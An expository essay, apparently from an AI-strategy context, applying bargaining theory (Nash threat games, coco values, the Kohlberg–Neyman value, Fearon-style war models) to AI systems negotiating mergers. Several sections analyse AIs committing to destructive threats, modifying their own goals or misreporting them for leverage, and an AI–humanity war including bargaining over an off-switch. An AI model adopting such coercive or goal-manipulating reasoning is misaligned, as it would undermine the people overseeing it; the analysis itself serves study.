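Nash assumes that a party gains nothing from having fewer threats, because each party can already bind itself to any threat it chooses. Having fewer options often helps in a conflict when a party could not otherwise commit itself. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it can frighten its opponent by making its own retreat impossible, but it would have no need to burn the bridge if it could already bind itself to stay.

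The assumption about single threats ensures that each party gets at least as much as it would under the pair of threats that is worst for it. Without the assumption, a party could get less than this merely because both sides had many threats to choose from.

The assumptions lead to the threat game as follows. Let V be party 1's equilibrium payoff, and suppose party 1 can use only its equilibrium threat. By the assumption about fewer threats, this restriction cannot raise the value of the game to party 1. By the assumption about single threats, we can then restrict party 2 to some single threat, again without raising that value. With one threat on each side, this is an ordinary bargaining problem with a fixed disagreement point, so Nash's rule applies. Party 1 gets at least V under that rule, because its equilibrium threat guarantees V against any threat. Since neither restriction raised the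 value to party 1, the original game must also be worth at least V to it.

By the same reasoning, party 2 gets at least its equilibrium payoff. The two equilibrium payoffs form a point on the Pareto frontier, so neither party can get more without the other getting less than its guarantee. The solution must therefore be the one that the threat game produces.

Treutlein points out that the proof treats the parties' threats as a separate set from the deals they can reach, so it does not carry over directly to his own model of cooperation without communication. A merger fits Nash's version better, because the threats are things the original AIs would do if talks failed and the deals are designs for their successor.

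### Finding the weights

The table of deals was easy to fill in because the game has only six outcomes. In a larger game it is easier to start from the weights. At a Nash deal, w₁(u₁ − d₁) equals w₂(u₂ − d₂), because each weight is inversely proportional to the party's gain. If S is the highest available value of w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂, it follows that

w₁·u₁ = (S + w₁·d₁ − w₂·d₂)/2

For given weights, AI 1 wants threats that make w₁·d₁ − w₂·d₂ as large as possible, and AI 2 wants threats that make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, one in which each party's gain equals the other's loss. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game of this kind has a value v. AI 1 can guarantee an average of at least v, and AI 2 can keep the average from going above v. We can therefore solve the threat game in five steps:

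1. Choose a pair of weights, w₁ and w₂.
2. Find S, the highest weighted sum w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ that any deal provides.
3. Solve the zero-sum game in which AI 1 tries to raise w₁·u₁ − w₂·u₂ and AI 2 tries to lower it. This gives the threats and the value v.
4. Split the weighted total so that w₁·u₁ = (S + v)/2 and w₂·u₂ = (S − v)/2.
5. Check whether some deal actually provides these payoffs. If none does, change the weights and start again.

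With weights of 1:2, the zero-sum game in the example has these payoffs, u₁ − 2u₂:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −4 | −8 | −8 |
| **Row 2** | 1 | −3 | −7 |

AI 1 plays row 2, where its payoff is higher in every column. AI 2 replies with column 3, so v is −7. The highest weighted total, u₁ + 2u₂, is 12. AI 1 gets (12 − 7)/2 = 2.5. AI 2's weighted payoff is (12 + 7)/2 = 9.5, which is a utility of 4.75. A mixture of (2, 5) and (4, 4) provides these payoffs, so the weights pass the check. Other weights fail it:

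| Weights, AI 1 : AI 2 | S | v | Payoffs after the split | What a successor with these weights would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 8 | −5 | (1.5, 6.5) | (4, 4) |
| 1:2 | 12 | −7 | (2.5, 4.75) | (2, 5), (4, 4) or any mixture of them |
| 1:3 | 17 | −9 | (4, 4.33) | (2, 5) |

Each failed ratio shows which way to adjust the weights. At 1:1, the successor would give AI 1 more than the split does, so AI 1's relative weight is too high. At 1:3, the successor would give AI 1 less, so that weight is too low. For a larger game, a computer can search over a single number, the ratio of the weights, and solve the zero-sum game at each ratio by linear programming.

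The procedure works because it satisfies both conditions for an equilibrium. The split equalizes the weighted gains, so it is the Nash deal for the disagreement point that the threats produce. The zero-sum solution means neither party can move this point to its own side of the line described earlier. Because the equilibrium payoffs are unique, any other weights that pass the check give the same payoffs.

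In effect, the procedure first treats weighted utility as transferable between the parties, then looks for weights at which they would not need to transfer any. Game theorists call such results fictitious-transfer solutions, as in the economist Roger Myerson's paper *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*.

### Building the successor

Suppose the AIs have agreed on (2.5, 4.75) and must build a successor that delivers it. Weights of 1:2 are not enough to single out this point, because it is on a straight stretch of the frontier. The successor would score 12 with (2, 5), with (4, 4) and with every mixture of the two.

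The makers therefore have to add an instruction to produce (2, 5) with 75% probability and (4, 4) with 25% probability. AI 1 then expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5, and AI 2 expects 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75. If the successor faces the same choice many times and payoffs add up, it could instead produce (2, 5) on 75% of the occasions and (4, 4) on the rest, without a random draw.

Both of these outcomes are in row 1, so the successor always uses AI 1's former resources to cooperate. It randomizes only over what it does with AI 2's, using them to cooperate a quarter of the time. Both AIs give up their independence in the merger, but because of AI 2's threat, the successor usually uses AI 2's former resources as AI 2 itself would have chosen.

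AI 2 would also make a mistake if it bargained over the weights alone. Because (4, 4) is a corner of the frontier, moving the ratio from 1:1 to 1:1.9 would leave AI 2's expected payoff at 4, but moving it to 1:2.1 would raise the payoff to 5.

### When the parties can pay each other

When utility is transferable, the weights are equal and the check in step 5 always succeeds, so you don't need to search for them. AI 1 receives (S + v)/2 and AI 2 receives (S − v)/2, where S is the highest total payoff in the game and v is the value of the zero-sum game with payoff u₁ − u₂.

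The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai call this the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. In *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they derive it by splitting any two-player game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive half of the sum of their payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each receives half of the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value adds the best result of the cooperative part to the value of the competitive part. The players maximize their total payoff and share it equally, and then the strategically weaker player pays the stronger.

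One of their examples shows that a player can make a sacrifice without being weak. The row player can decline, which leaves both players with nothing, or sacrifice, which costs it $1 and gives the column player $3. Sacrificing gives the highest total, $2. In the competitive part, the row player would decline, because sacrificing would put it $4 behind, so v is 0. The players should therefore split the $2 equally. The row player makes the sacrifice and the column player pays it $2, which leaves each with $1.

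In Treutlein's game, payments would make AI 2's threat more profitable. The highest total payoff is 8 and v is −5, so AI 1 gets 1.5 and AI 2 gets 6.5. Without payments, no combination of rows and columns gives a payoff of 6.5 to AI 2, which is why these payoffs failed the check with weights of 1:1. With payments, the AIs can produce (4, 4) and AI 1 can hand over 2.5. Being able to pay makes AI 1 worse off, since it gets 1.5 instead of the 4 it would get by bargaining from (3, 3).

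Bargaining rules other than Nash's also support the formula. Nash, Howard Raiffa, and Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal each proposed a solution for games with threats, based on different bargaining rules. Kalai and Kalai show that these solutions, and one that Reinhard Selten proposed in 1960, all coincide when utility is transferable.

Kalai and Kalai also extend the coco value to players who hold private information, as long as everyone can check the relevant facts after the game. Differing forecasts of the weather or the market meet this condition, but a person's private enjoyment of a work of art does not. A hidden utility function would pose the same kind of problem, so two AIs would need a way to verify each other's goals before using the formula.

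### Bargaining while the threats are in force

Nash's game has one round of threats and one deal. In Abreu and Pearce's model, two equally patient parties act and collect payoffs in every period until one accepts the other's terms and they sign an enforceable contract. If everyone is known to be rational, almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium. Abreu and Pearce therefore add a small probability that each party will stick inflexibly to a fixed plan. One possible plan is to demand the payoff from Nash's threat game, accept nothing less, and take the threatened action while waiting.

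Rational parties then pretend to be inflexible and wait for each other to give in. As the probability of real inflexibility approaches zero, their equilibrium payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game, largely regardless of which other inflexible plans are possible.

Treutlein's game illustrates why. Suppose AI 2 demands 4.75 and plays column 3 while it waits, and AI 1 holds out for (4, 4) and plays row 2. While they wait, AI 1 gets −3 when it could have 2.5 by giving in, so it loses 5.5 per unit of time for the chance to gain 1.5, a ratio of about 3.7. AI 2 gets 2 when it could have 4, so it loses 2 per unit of time for the chance to gain 0.75, a ratio of about 2.7. AI 1 will keep waiting only if AI 2 seems likely to give in soon, but the longer AI 2 holds out, the more inflexible it looks. When the initial probability of inflexibility is tiny, even a small difference between the ratios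 leads AI 1 to give in almost immediately.

AI 2 could not get the same result by playing column 2 while it waited, because AI 1 would then receive 3 in every period, more than the 2.5 on offer, and would have no reason to accept.

The result depends on enforceable contracts. Without them, a party that accepts an offer has no guarantee of future payoffs. Abreu and Pearce note that a vast range of outcomes can then be equilibria, even when each party might be inflexible.

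## How much weight the power to do damage buys

In Nash's threat game, a party gains by committing to do damage if talks fail. How much it gains depends on what the other side would lose, what the threatening party would lose by carrying out the threat, and the bargaining weights.

### When a threat pays

For any pair of weights, party 1's weighted payoff is (S + w₁·d₁ − w₂·d₂)/2, where S is the highest weighted total that a deal can provide. Suppose party 1 can commit to an action that would lower party 2's disagreement payoff by D, at a self-cost of c. Party 1 gains because w₂·d₂ falls by w₂·D, and it loses because w₁·d₁ falls by w₁·c. The threat therefore improves its deal when

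w₂·D > w₁·c

The victim's loss times the victim's weight must be greater than the threatener's loss times the threatener's weight. If AI 2 carried out its threat in Treutlein's game, AI 1 would lose six units and AI 2 would lose one. Even at weights of 1:2, which count AI 2's loss double, AI 1's weighted loss is three times AI 2's.

The weights in this test are those of the deal the parties would make without the threat. On a smooth or straight part of the frontier, the test works for threats of any size, because all the disagreement points that lead to a given deal lie on a line with slope w₁/w₂. The threat moves the disagreement point left by c and down by D, which puts it on the side of the line that favors party 1 if D/c is greater than w₁/w₂. At a corner of the frontier, many lines lead to the same deal, so a small threat may leave both shares unchanged.

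Because each weight is proportional to 1 divided by that party's gain, we can write the condition without weights. The threat benefits the threatener if the damage to the victim, as a fraction of the victim's gain from the deal, is larger than the damage to the threatener, as a fraction of the threatener's gain. The units cancel, so measuring a party's utility in larger numbers does not make that party easier to threaten.

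On a curved frontier, threats have diminishing returns. In the circle example, when party 2's fallback is −0.5, party 1's weight has risen to 0.576 and party 2's has fallen to 0.424. From there, a further threat helps party 1 only if it does more than about 1.36 units of damage to party 2 for each unit of harm it does to party 1. At equal weights, anything above one unit would have been enough.

### A free option to do $1,000 of damage

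When utility is transferable, the weights are equal, and a threat that would do D of damage to the other side and cost you c to carry out is worth (D − c)/2 to you. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, an online essay by the pseudonymous Diffractor, gives the simplest case. If you gain an option that you don't care about and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. If using it would cost you $200, you can demand only $400, and if it would cost $1,000 or more, the threat is worthless.

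The $500 doesn't depend on which of the main bargaining rules the parties use, since these rules all give the same result when the parties can pay each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates this with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1, and they share the customers equally if they go to the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where vendor 1 makes $300 and vendor 2 makes $100. With an agreement, vendor 1 takes the beach, vendor 2 takes the airport, and they make $680 in total. Vendor 1 ends up with $440 and vendor 2 with $240, of which $160 is a payment from vendor 1.

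Vendor 2 is paid well for staying away from the beach because going there would cost vendor 1 $300 and would also be the better business decision for vendor 2. The formula treats this kind of competition the same as deliberate harm. If vendor 2 also finds a way to scare off $200 worth of vendor 1's trade at no cost to itself, the fallbacks become $100 each. Each vendor now gets $340, although the hot dogs and the customers are the same as before.

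Diffractor argues that splitting gains in this way encourages everyone to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other, purely for their effect on negotiations. The essay traces the problem to the formula's assumption that an extra option can never leave a party with less. Kalai and Kalai defend this assumption as natural for an arbitrator, who would want players to reveal all their options because some may increase the total. That is a good reason to reward vendor 2 for being willing to work at the airport, but a poor one to reward it for frightening off customers, which can only reduce the total.

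### Goals that are cheap to wreck

Two equally capable AI systems can differ in how much damage they can do to each other's goals. Suppose AI 1 wants certain ancient forests to remain undisturbed and AI 2 wants as many paperclips as possible. If they merged, their successor would control 100 units of resources, and each AI would gain 1 unit of utility for each unit of resources that went to its goal. Without a merger or an attack, each would get 40, and the rest would be lost to duplicated work and defences. They would therefore agree to split the 100 equally in a merger.

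Suppose each AI can spend 2 units on an attack. AI 2 can burn forests that take centuries to regrow, a loss to AI 1 equivalent to 30 units. With the same effort, AI 1 can destroy a paperclip factory worth 3 units, which AI 2 can rebuild. If both commit to attack, the fallbacks are 40 − 2 − 30 = 8 for AI 1 and 40 − 2 − 3 = 35 for AI 2. The deal becomes 36.5 for AI 1 and 63.5 for AI 2. AI 1 loses more than a quarter of its share because of what it wants, even though it controls as much as AI 2 and can attack with equal force. Only the shares change here because the frontier is straight. On a curved frontier, AI 1's weight would fall too.

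Goals also differ in how bad the worst outcome can be. For an AI that wants paperclips, the worst outcome is having none, so an enemy can take away only the paperclips it would otherwise have had. An AI that wants as few paperclips as possible has no such limit on its losses, because an enemy can keep making paperclips until the enemy's resources run out.

This gives a party a reason to change its preferences before bargaining. AI 1 could modify itself to want as many trees as possible, anywhere, so that an attacker would have to do far more work to cause the same loss. If the new goal were as robust as AI 2's, AI 1 would get 50 units instead of 36.5. By its original standards, the change is worthwhile if a unit spent on the new goal is worth at least 73% of a unit spent on the old one. A new goal unrelated to the ancient forests would not meet that threshold. Lying about its goal would not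 easily avoid this problem, because the successor would then serve the goal that AI 1 had reported.

The threatening party can also gain by changing its preferences, because an AI that enjoyed burning forests would lose nothing by burning them. One reader of Diffractor's essay raised a related problem with rules that count only what each party would actually want to do if talks broke down. Under such a rule, a party could gain by adopting preferences that made hurting the other side its best choice. The reader did not consider this a very strong objection, because the proposed rules give the parties no incentive to report their preferences honestly anyway.

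### Winning as well as hurting

In these examples, an attacker destroys things without taking them. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and using the power to hurt to make someone hand it over. The political scientist James Fearon combined winning and costs in a 1995 model of war as failed bargaining. Two sides dispute a pot worth 1. Side 1 would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the sides c₁ and c₂. Their disagreement payoffs are p − c₁ and 1 − p − c₂, so both prefer peace to war if side 1 receives any share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Nash's rule selects the midpoint:

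share of side 1 = p + (c₂ − c₁)/2

Suppose side 1 would win a war with probability p = 0.6, and war would cost side 1 c₁ = 0.1 and side 2 c₂ = 0.3. Side 1 would accept anything above 0.5, side 2 would concede anything below 0.9, and side 1 gets the midpoint, 0.7. That is 0.1 more than its probability of winning, because war would cost side 2 more. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, derive the same formula for disputes such as lawsuits, strikes and wars, where the costs are what each side would spend on the fight itself.

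Raising a side's probability of winning by 0.1 adds 0.1 to its share, but raising the damage it can do to the other side by 0.1 adds only 0.05. A better chance of winning raises one side's fallback and lowers the other's by the same amount, while damage to the other side lowers only the other side's fallback. The power to do damage can still earn a share for a side that has no chance of winning. If side 1 were certain to lose, but fighting would do 0.1 of damage to side 1 and 0.5 to side 2, side 1 would still get a share of 0.2.

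The formula gives each side's share, but the successor's weights depend on the frontier. If each side's utility is the square root of its share of the resources, the frontier is the quarter circle from the earlier example. With the same disagreement payoffs of 0.5 and 0.1, Nash's rule gives side 1 about 68% of the resources and a weight of about 0.59.

When war would destroy part of the pot, the likely winner's expected payoff from fighting falls most. In the version of the model in the philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, fighting destroys a proportion d of whatever the winner gets. A side with a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the pot expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and the other side expects 0.32. Nash's rule gives the stronger side 0.58, slightly less than its chance of winning. As the war becomes more destructive, the split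 moves towards half each, because even a side that is sure to win would gain little by fighting.

### When strength is hidden or changing

If both sides agree on p, this model always allows a deal that both prefer to war. If their estimates differ, they can reach a deal only if the gap between the estimates is smaller than the combined cost of fighting, so the lower that cost, the smaller the disagreement needed to rule out a deal. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 and 0.3, but side 1 puts its own chance of winning at 0.8, while side 2 puts side 1's chance at 0.3. Side 1 wants at least 0.7 and side 2 will concede at most 0.6, so no deal is acceptable to both.

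A side that knows its own strength can't always avoid a fight by announcing it. Suppose side 1 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and side 2 thinks both are equally likely. Fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and side 2 makes a single final offer of a share of the prize. If it offers 0.7, side 1 accepts whether it is strong or weak, and side 2 keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.3, a weak side 1 accepts, leaving side 2 with 0.7, but a strong one fights, leaving side 2 with 0.1 on average. The low offer is worth 0.4 to side 2 on average, so side 2 makes it, and there is a war half the time. Announcing its strength wouldn't help a strong side 1, because a weak one could make the same claim.

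Supporters of merging have suggested that the parties agree in advance on a way to check claims of hidden strength, and that each commit to giving the other more if the check confirms the other's claim. Critics reply that just learning that a secret weapon exists would help the other side prepare for it. They also argue that a check neither side could cheat might require both to hand over nearly everything to a neutral system, which would come close to merging before they had agreed on terms.

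Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and concludes that war is relatively likely. He thinks the two sides would probably disagree about who would win, for these reasons among others:

- No such war has happened before, and the two sides would be vulnerable to different weapons.
- AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in new conditions.
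- Humans and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and many humans may assume that AI can never be more than a tool.

He also points out that nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. A test score is an even poorer guide to the weights two AIs would agree on in a merger, because those also depend on how much an attack would set back the rival's goals and how much the attacker would lose by carrying it out.

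Some of the causes of war that Goldstein discusses would be weaker between two AIs that work in similar ways, but changes in relative power would still be a problem. Suppose the pot is worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and the winner of a war this year keeps both. Side A would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. If the sides bargain one year at a time, A can get at most the whole pot this year and 0.2 next year, a total of 1.2. A therefore attacks, even though both sides know the odds exactly.

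A permanent agreement would avoid this war. If A received 0.7 in both years, A would get 1.4 in total and B would get 0.6, compared with the 0.5 B could expect from fighting now. Such a treaty is hard to enforce once B is stronger. A completed merger avoids this problem because there is no longer a separate B to demand new terms, but the problem remains during the merger, while resources are changing hands.

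Goldstein notes that some bargains shift power themselves, such as a deal on whether AIs may improve themselves or whether humans keep an off-switch.

### Spending on weapons that nobody uses

If being able to do damage gets a party a better deal, it has a reason to buy that ability. Suppose each of two parties can pay $300 for the ability to do $1,000 of damage to the other at no further cost. If only one buys it, the threat gains that party $500, so it ends up $200 ahead and the other loses $500. Each is better off buying, whatever the other does, but if both buy, their threats cancel out and each has lost $300.

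In Schaller and Skaperdas's model, each side decides how much to spend on preparing for a fight before they bargain. If a 1% increase in preparation raises a side's fighting strength half as much as a 1% increase in effort during the fight, two equal sides each spend an eighth of the pot on preparing. They then divide the pot equally, as they could have done without preparing.

When the sides are unequal, the stronger one may prefer to fight. Suppose it would have 16-to-1 odds of winning if both sides prepared expecting to fight. If they expect to bargain instead, each spends 8% of the pot on preparation, and the stronger side gets 80%, which leaves it with 72%. The weaker side spends this much because preparation gets it a better deal. If the stronger side can commit to fighting before anyone prepares, the weaker side spends only about 0.3%. The stronger side then wins 94% of the time and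 ends up with a net 83% of the pot on average. This works only if it rules out bargaining in advance, because once the weapons exist, both sides would gain by settling.

How much parties arm depends on the bargaining rule they use. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) studies two parties with a claim to the same land. Each divides its labour between making guns and producing goods, which also requires land. More guns give a party a better chance of winning all the land in a fight. Because each extra piece of land adds less than the last, both parties prefer dividing the land to gambling on all of it. They choose their guns first and then divide the land by a fixed rule. The paper compares the equal-gains, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-sacrifice rules. Under equal sacrifice, both parties give up the same amount compared with their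 best possible deal, the one that leaves the other side no better off than if they had fought.

When the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much the parties spend on guns. Anbarci and colleagues prove that spending is highest under equal gains and lowest under equal sacrifice. Under equal gains, a party's guns improve its own fallback and worsen the other's, and both changes directly affect the division of land. Under equal sacrifice, guns affect the division only through each party's best possible deal. A party that makes more guns worsens the other's best deal, but it also uses up labour that would have made its own best deal more valuable.

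To see the size of the difference, suppose each party's output is the square root of its land times its labour, neither has any land of its own, and each party's chance of winning is its share of all the guns. Solving the model gives these figures:

| Rule | Share of labour spent on guns | Output, compared with a world without guns |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 45% | 74% |
| Nash | 35% | 80% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 81% |
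| Equal sacrifice | 27% | 86% |

Anbarci and colleagues did not prove where Nash's rule falls in this order, but in their simulations it was closest to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as it is here. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later study that adds trade between the parties, reports that Nash's rule always leads to some spending on arms. If the gains from trade are large, either the equal-gains or the equal-sacrifice rule can support peace with no arms.

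These results suggest that AI systems could save resources by agreeing, before they build any weapons, on a rule that gives threats little weight. The advantage disappears on a straight frontier, where all four rules choose the same deal. It is also less certain when the parties differ. In numerical work, Anbarci and colleagues found that equal sacrifice was still best for both sides unless the differences were large, in which case no rule was best for both. The equal-sacrifice rule also compares one party's losses with the other's, so two AIs with unrelated goals would first have to agree on a common scale.

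Some supporters of merging think the AIs could skip the arms race by predicting its result and bargaining from there. This would work only if they made the same prediction and each could check that the other was not secretly arming. In the model of Anbarci and colleagues, the parties spend on arms because they cannot make enforceable agreements about them.

### Merging before anyone knows who is stronger

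The parties could also merge before they know which of them will be stronger. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers this kind of early deal between states. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

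How much better the deal is depends on how each side values resources. Forethought assumes that multiplying a side's resources by ten always adds the same amount to its utility. An even chance of 10,000 units or 1 unit is then worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so the deal is worth fifty times as much. If utility were instead proportional to resources, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units, the same as the deal. Two AIs with proportional utility would therefore gain nothing from replacing the gamble with the deal, but they would still gain by avoiding a war and by not spending on weapons.

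The benefit of the deal shrinks as the parties learn who is likely to win. On Forethought's assumptions, a side with a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at about 4,000 units and would still accept an even split. At 95%, it values the gamble at about 6,300 units and would refuse an even split, though it might accept a more favourable one. Since new information tends to move the odds away from even, Forethought concludes that waiting reduces the expected benefit. But acting early commits the parties before they have had time to reflect on their values, which Forethought regards as a serious drawback.

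Enforcement is the other main obstacle. A state that becomes confident it can take everything has a strong reason to break the agreement, and sanctions or a bad reputation may not stop it. Forethought suggests that the two sides could grow at the same rate, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers. If two AIs merged fully, neither would remain to break the agreement, but each would have to hand over its resources when it might be about to win.

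Merging early would not remove threats from the bargaining. If a party has a 50% chance of later being able to do $1,000 of damage at no cost to itself, its expected disagreement advantage is $500, so this prospect is already worth $250 in a deal made today. Merging early also would not protect a party with fragile goals. AI 1 and AI 2 may not know which of them will be stronger, but if one of them values forests, both already know that its goals are easy to damage because forests burn easily.

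## Threats among three or more AI systems

When three AI systems negotiate a merger, two of them can threaten the third together, and a system that is weak alone may gain because it can join either of the others. Nash's method for two parties therefore needs an extension that covers every possible group.

### Measuring what a group can threaten

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described a game by the total payoff that each coalition of players could guarantee itself against everyone else. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the proceeds on that basis satisfies four plausible conditions. He also saw a weakness in the approach, since it treats a threat that harms only its target the same as one that harms both sides. Harsanyi proposed a remedy in 1963, based on Nash's threat game. In *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), Kohlberg and Neyman gave a set of axioms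 and a simpler formula for Harsanyi's solution, which they call the value.

The formula starts from the threat power of each coalition. Suppose the members of a coalition act as one player and everyone else acts as another. The coalition tries to maximize its total payoff minus the others' total, and the others try to minimize this difference. The coalition's threat power is the value of this zero-sum game. The others' threat power is the same number with the opposite sign, and the threat power of all the parties together is the highest total payoff available.

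A party's share is an average over the coalitions that include it. We first average their threat powers within each coalition size, and then average the results across sizes:

share of party i = (δᵢ,₁ + δᵢ,₂ + … + δᵢ,ₙ)/n

Here n is the number of parties, and δᵢ,ₖ is the average threat power of the coalitions of size k that include party i. With two parties, a party's share is half of the highest total plus half of its own threat power, as in Nash's threat game. Equivalently, if the parties enter a room in random order, a party's share is the average threat power of the group made up of itself and everyone who entered before it.

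Kohlberg and Neyman prove that this is the only rule that satisfies five axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the highest total payoff available.
- **Symmetry.** Two parties with identical payoffs and interchangeable actions get the same share.
- **Null player.** A party that always has a payoff of zero and cannot affect anyone's payoff gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the same parties play two unrelated games at once, each party's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.
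- **Balanced threats.** If every coalition has a threat power of zero, every party gets zero.

For any game, Kohlberg and Neyman construct another with the opposite threat powers. If the parties play both at once, every threat power is zero, so each party's total share is zero. By additivity, a party's share in one game is then minus its share in the other. The same opposite game works for every game with the same threat powers, so the shares depend only on threat powers. Any list of threat powers can be built from simple games in which a fixed group gains or loses together, and the axioms determine the shares in those games.

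Removing any of the axioms would allow other rules. Without the null-player axiom, for instance, the parties could simply split the total equally.

The value assumes that utility is transferable, so it determines the parties' shares while the weights in their successor stay equal. When utility isn't transferable, Treutlein thinks that a threat game among more than two parties still has an equilibrium but may have several.

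### An example with three AIs

This example applies the formula to a case not in Kohlberg and Neyman's paper. AIs 1 and 2 each produce 1 unit of output. AI 3 produces nothing, but it can destroy either producer's output at a loss to itself of c, where c is between 0 and 1. The highest total is 2, because no attack happens if the AIs make a deal.

If AI 3 had no weapon, it would get nothing and the producers would keep 1 each. With the weapon, the threat powers are:

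| Coalition | What happens if the two sides fight | Threat power | c = 0 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | AIs 2 and 3 destroy AI 1's output | −(1 − c) | −1 | −0.5 |
| AI 2 | AIs 1 and 3 destroy AI 2's output | −(1 − c) | −1 | −0.5 |
| AI 3 | AI 3 destroys one producer's output | −(1 + c) | −1 | −1.5 |
| AIs 1 and 2 | AI 3 destroys one producer's output | 1 + c | 1 | 1.5 |
| AIs 1 and 3 | They destroy AI 2's output | 1 − c | 1 | 0.5 |
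| AIs 2 and 3 | They destroy AI 1's output | 1 − c | 1 | 0.5 |
| All three | No fight | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AI 3's average is −(1 + c) for coalitions of one, 1 − c for coalitions of two, and 2 for all three. Its share is therefore

(−(1 + c) + (1 − c) + 2)/3 = (2/3)(1 − c)

Each of the two producers gets (2 + c)/3. When attacking costs nothing (c = 0), the AI that produces nothing gets 0.67, as much as each producer. At c = 0.5, it gets 0.33 and each producer gets 0.83.

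Shapley's original method would give AI 3 two thirds however much AI 3 lost by attacking, even if it lost ten times as much as it destroyed. The method calculates what AIs 1 and 2 could guarantee themselves if AI 3 did its worst, and ignores AI 3's own losses from doing so.

### The order of mergers

Now suppose AIs 1 and 2 merge before they bargain with AI 3. Only two parties are left, and the merged producer's threat power is 1 + c. AI 3 gets

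(2 − (1 + c))/2 = (1 − c)/2

At c = 0, AI 3's share falls from 0.67 to 0.5, although its weapon and the producers' output have not changed. AI 3 could respond by merging with one of the producers first. The table gives the shares at c = 0.5, assuming that the two AIs that merge first split the gain from merging equally.

| | AI 1 | AI 2 | AI 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three bargain together | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.333 |
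| AIs 1 and 2 merge first | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.250 |
| AIs 1 and 3 merge first | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.375 |

Any two of the AIs gain by merging first, which leaves the third worse off. AI 1 does equally well with either partner, so the formula gives no reason to expect one pairing over the other.

With three parties, the formula implies that any pair gains by merging first if the three pairs' threat powers add up to more than the highest total payoff. The pair's joint gain is one sixth of the difference. Here the threat powers add up to 3 − c and the highest total payoff is 2, so the joint gain is (1 − c)/6.

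*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal 2003) shows that, with any number of parties, two of them gain by combining if the others reduce their complementarity, which is how much more the two are worth together than separately. To apply this to the example at c = 0, we can set each coalition's worth to what it would get by bargaining as one party against the rest. AIs 1 and 2 are then worth 0.5 each and 1.5 together, so their complementarity is 0.5. If AI 3 is already in the coalition, adding either AI 1 or AI 2 raises the coalition's worth by 1, and adding both raises it by only 1.5, so AI 3 reduces their complementarity to −0.5.

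There is also a choice of method when the parties act and pay one another over many stages. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) extends the value to such games in two ways. One calculates each coalition's threat power over the whole future. The other applies the formula at each stage, treating the parties' later shares as already settled. The two methods always give the same result for two parties, but the paper includes a three-party game in which they differ. In its simulations, the methods usually identified the same player as stronger but could give substantially different payments. Three AIs that had accepted threat-based shares could therefore still disagree about how to calculate them.

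### Copies that bargain as one party or as many

Copies of one AI could merge and bargain as one party, or each could bargain for itself. Which is better depends on the kind of threat they face.

Suppose n copies each produce 1, and an outsider can destroy the output of any one of them by giving up c of its own payoff. The same calculation as before gives the outsider (1 − c)·n/(n + 1) if the copies bargain separately and (1 − c)/2 if they merge first. With nine copies and c = 0, it gets 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The outsider does better against separate copies because it could side with some of them against the others.

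One of Kohlberg and Neyman's applications has the opposite result. Many owners each need approval for a project worth 1, such as converting offices into apartments, and a regulator can only approve or reject all the projects together. The value measures how much the regulator could extract in bribes. If the regulator forms a coalition with fewer than half of the owners, the coalition's best threat is to reject everything, which leaves both sides with nothing and gives a threat power of zero. With more than half, the coalition would lose more than the other owners from a rejection, so it approves the projects. Its threat power then rises steadily with the fraction of owners it includes, reaching the whole output when it includes all of them. The regulator gets the average threat power over all fractions, which is 25% of the output.

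If the owners merged first, this would become a two-party game, and the regulator would get 50%. Separate owners do better here because rejection hurts them all, so the regulator cannot use it to hurt some owners and benefit others.

Copying also changes how much the threatening side can get. If two regulators must both approve, together they get about 42% of the output. If approval from either is enough, they get only about 8%, because one regulator's refusal has no effect unless the other also refuses. An AI with a veto would therefore gain by splitting into two copies that bargain separately and must both approve, and lose if either copy could approve alone.

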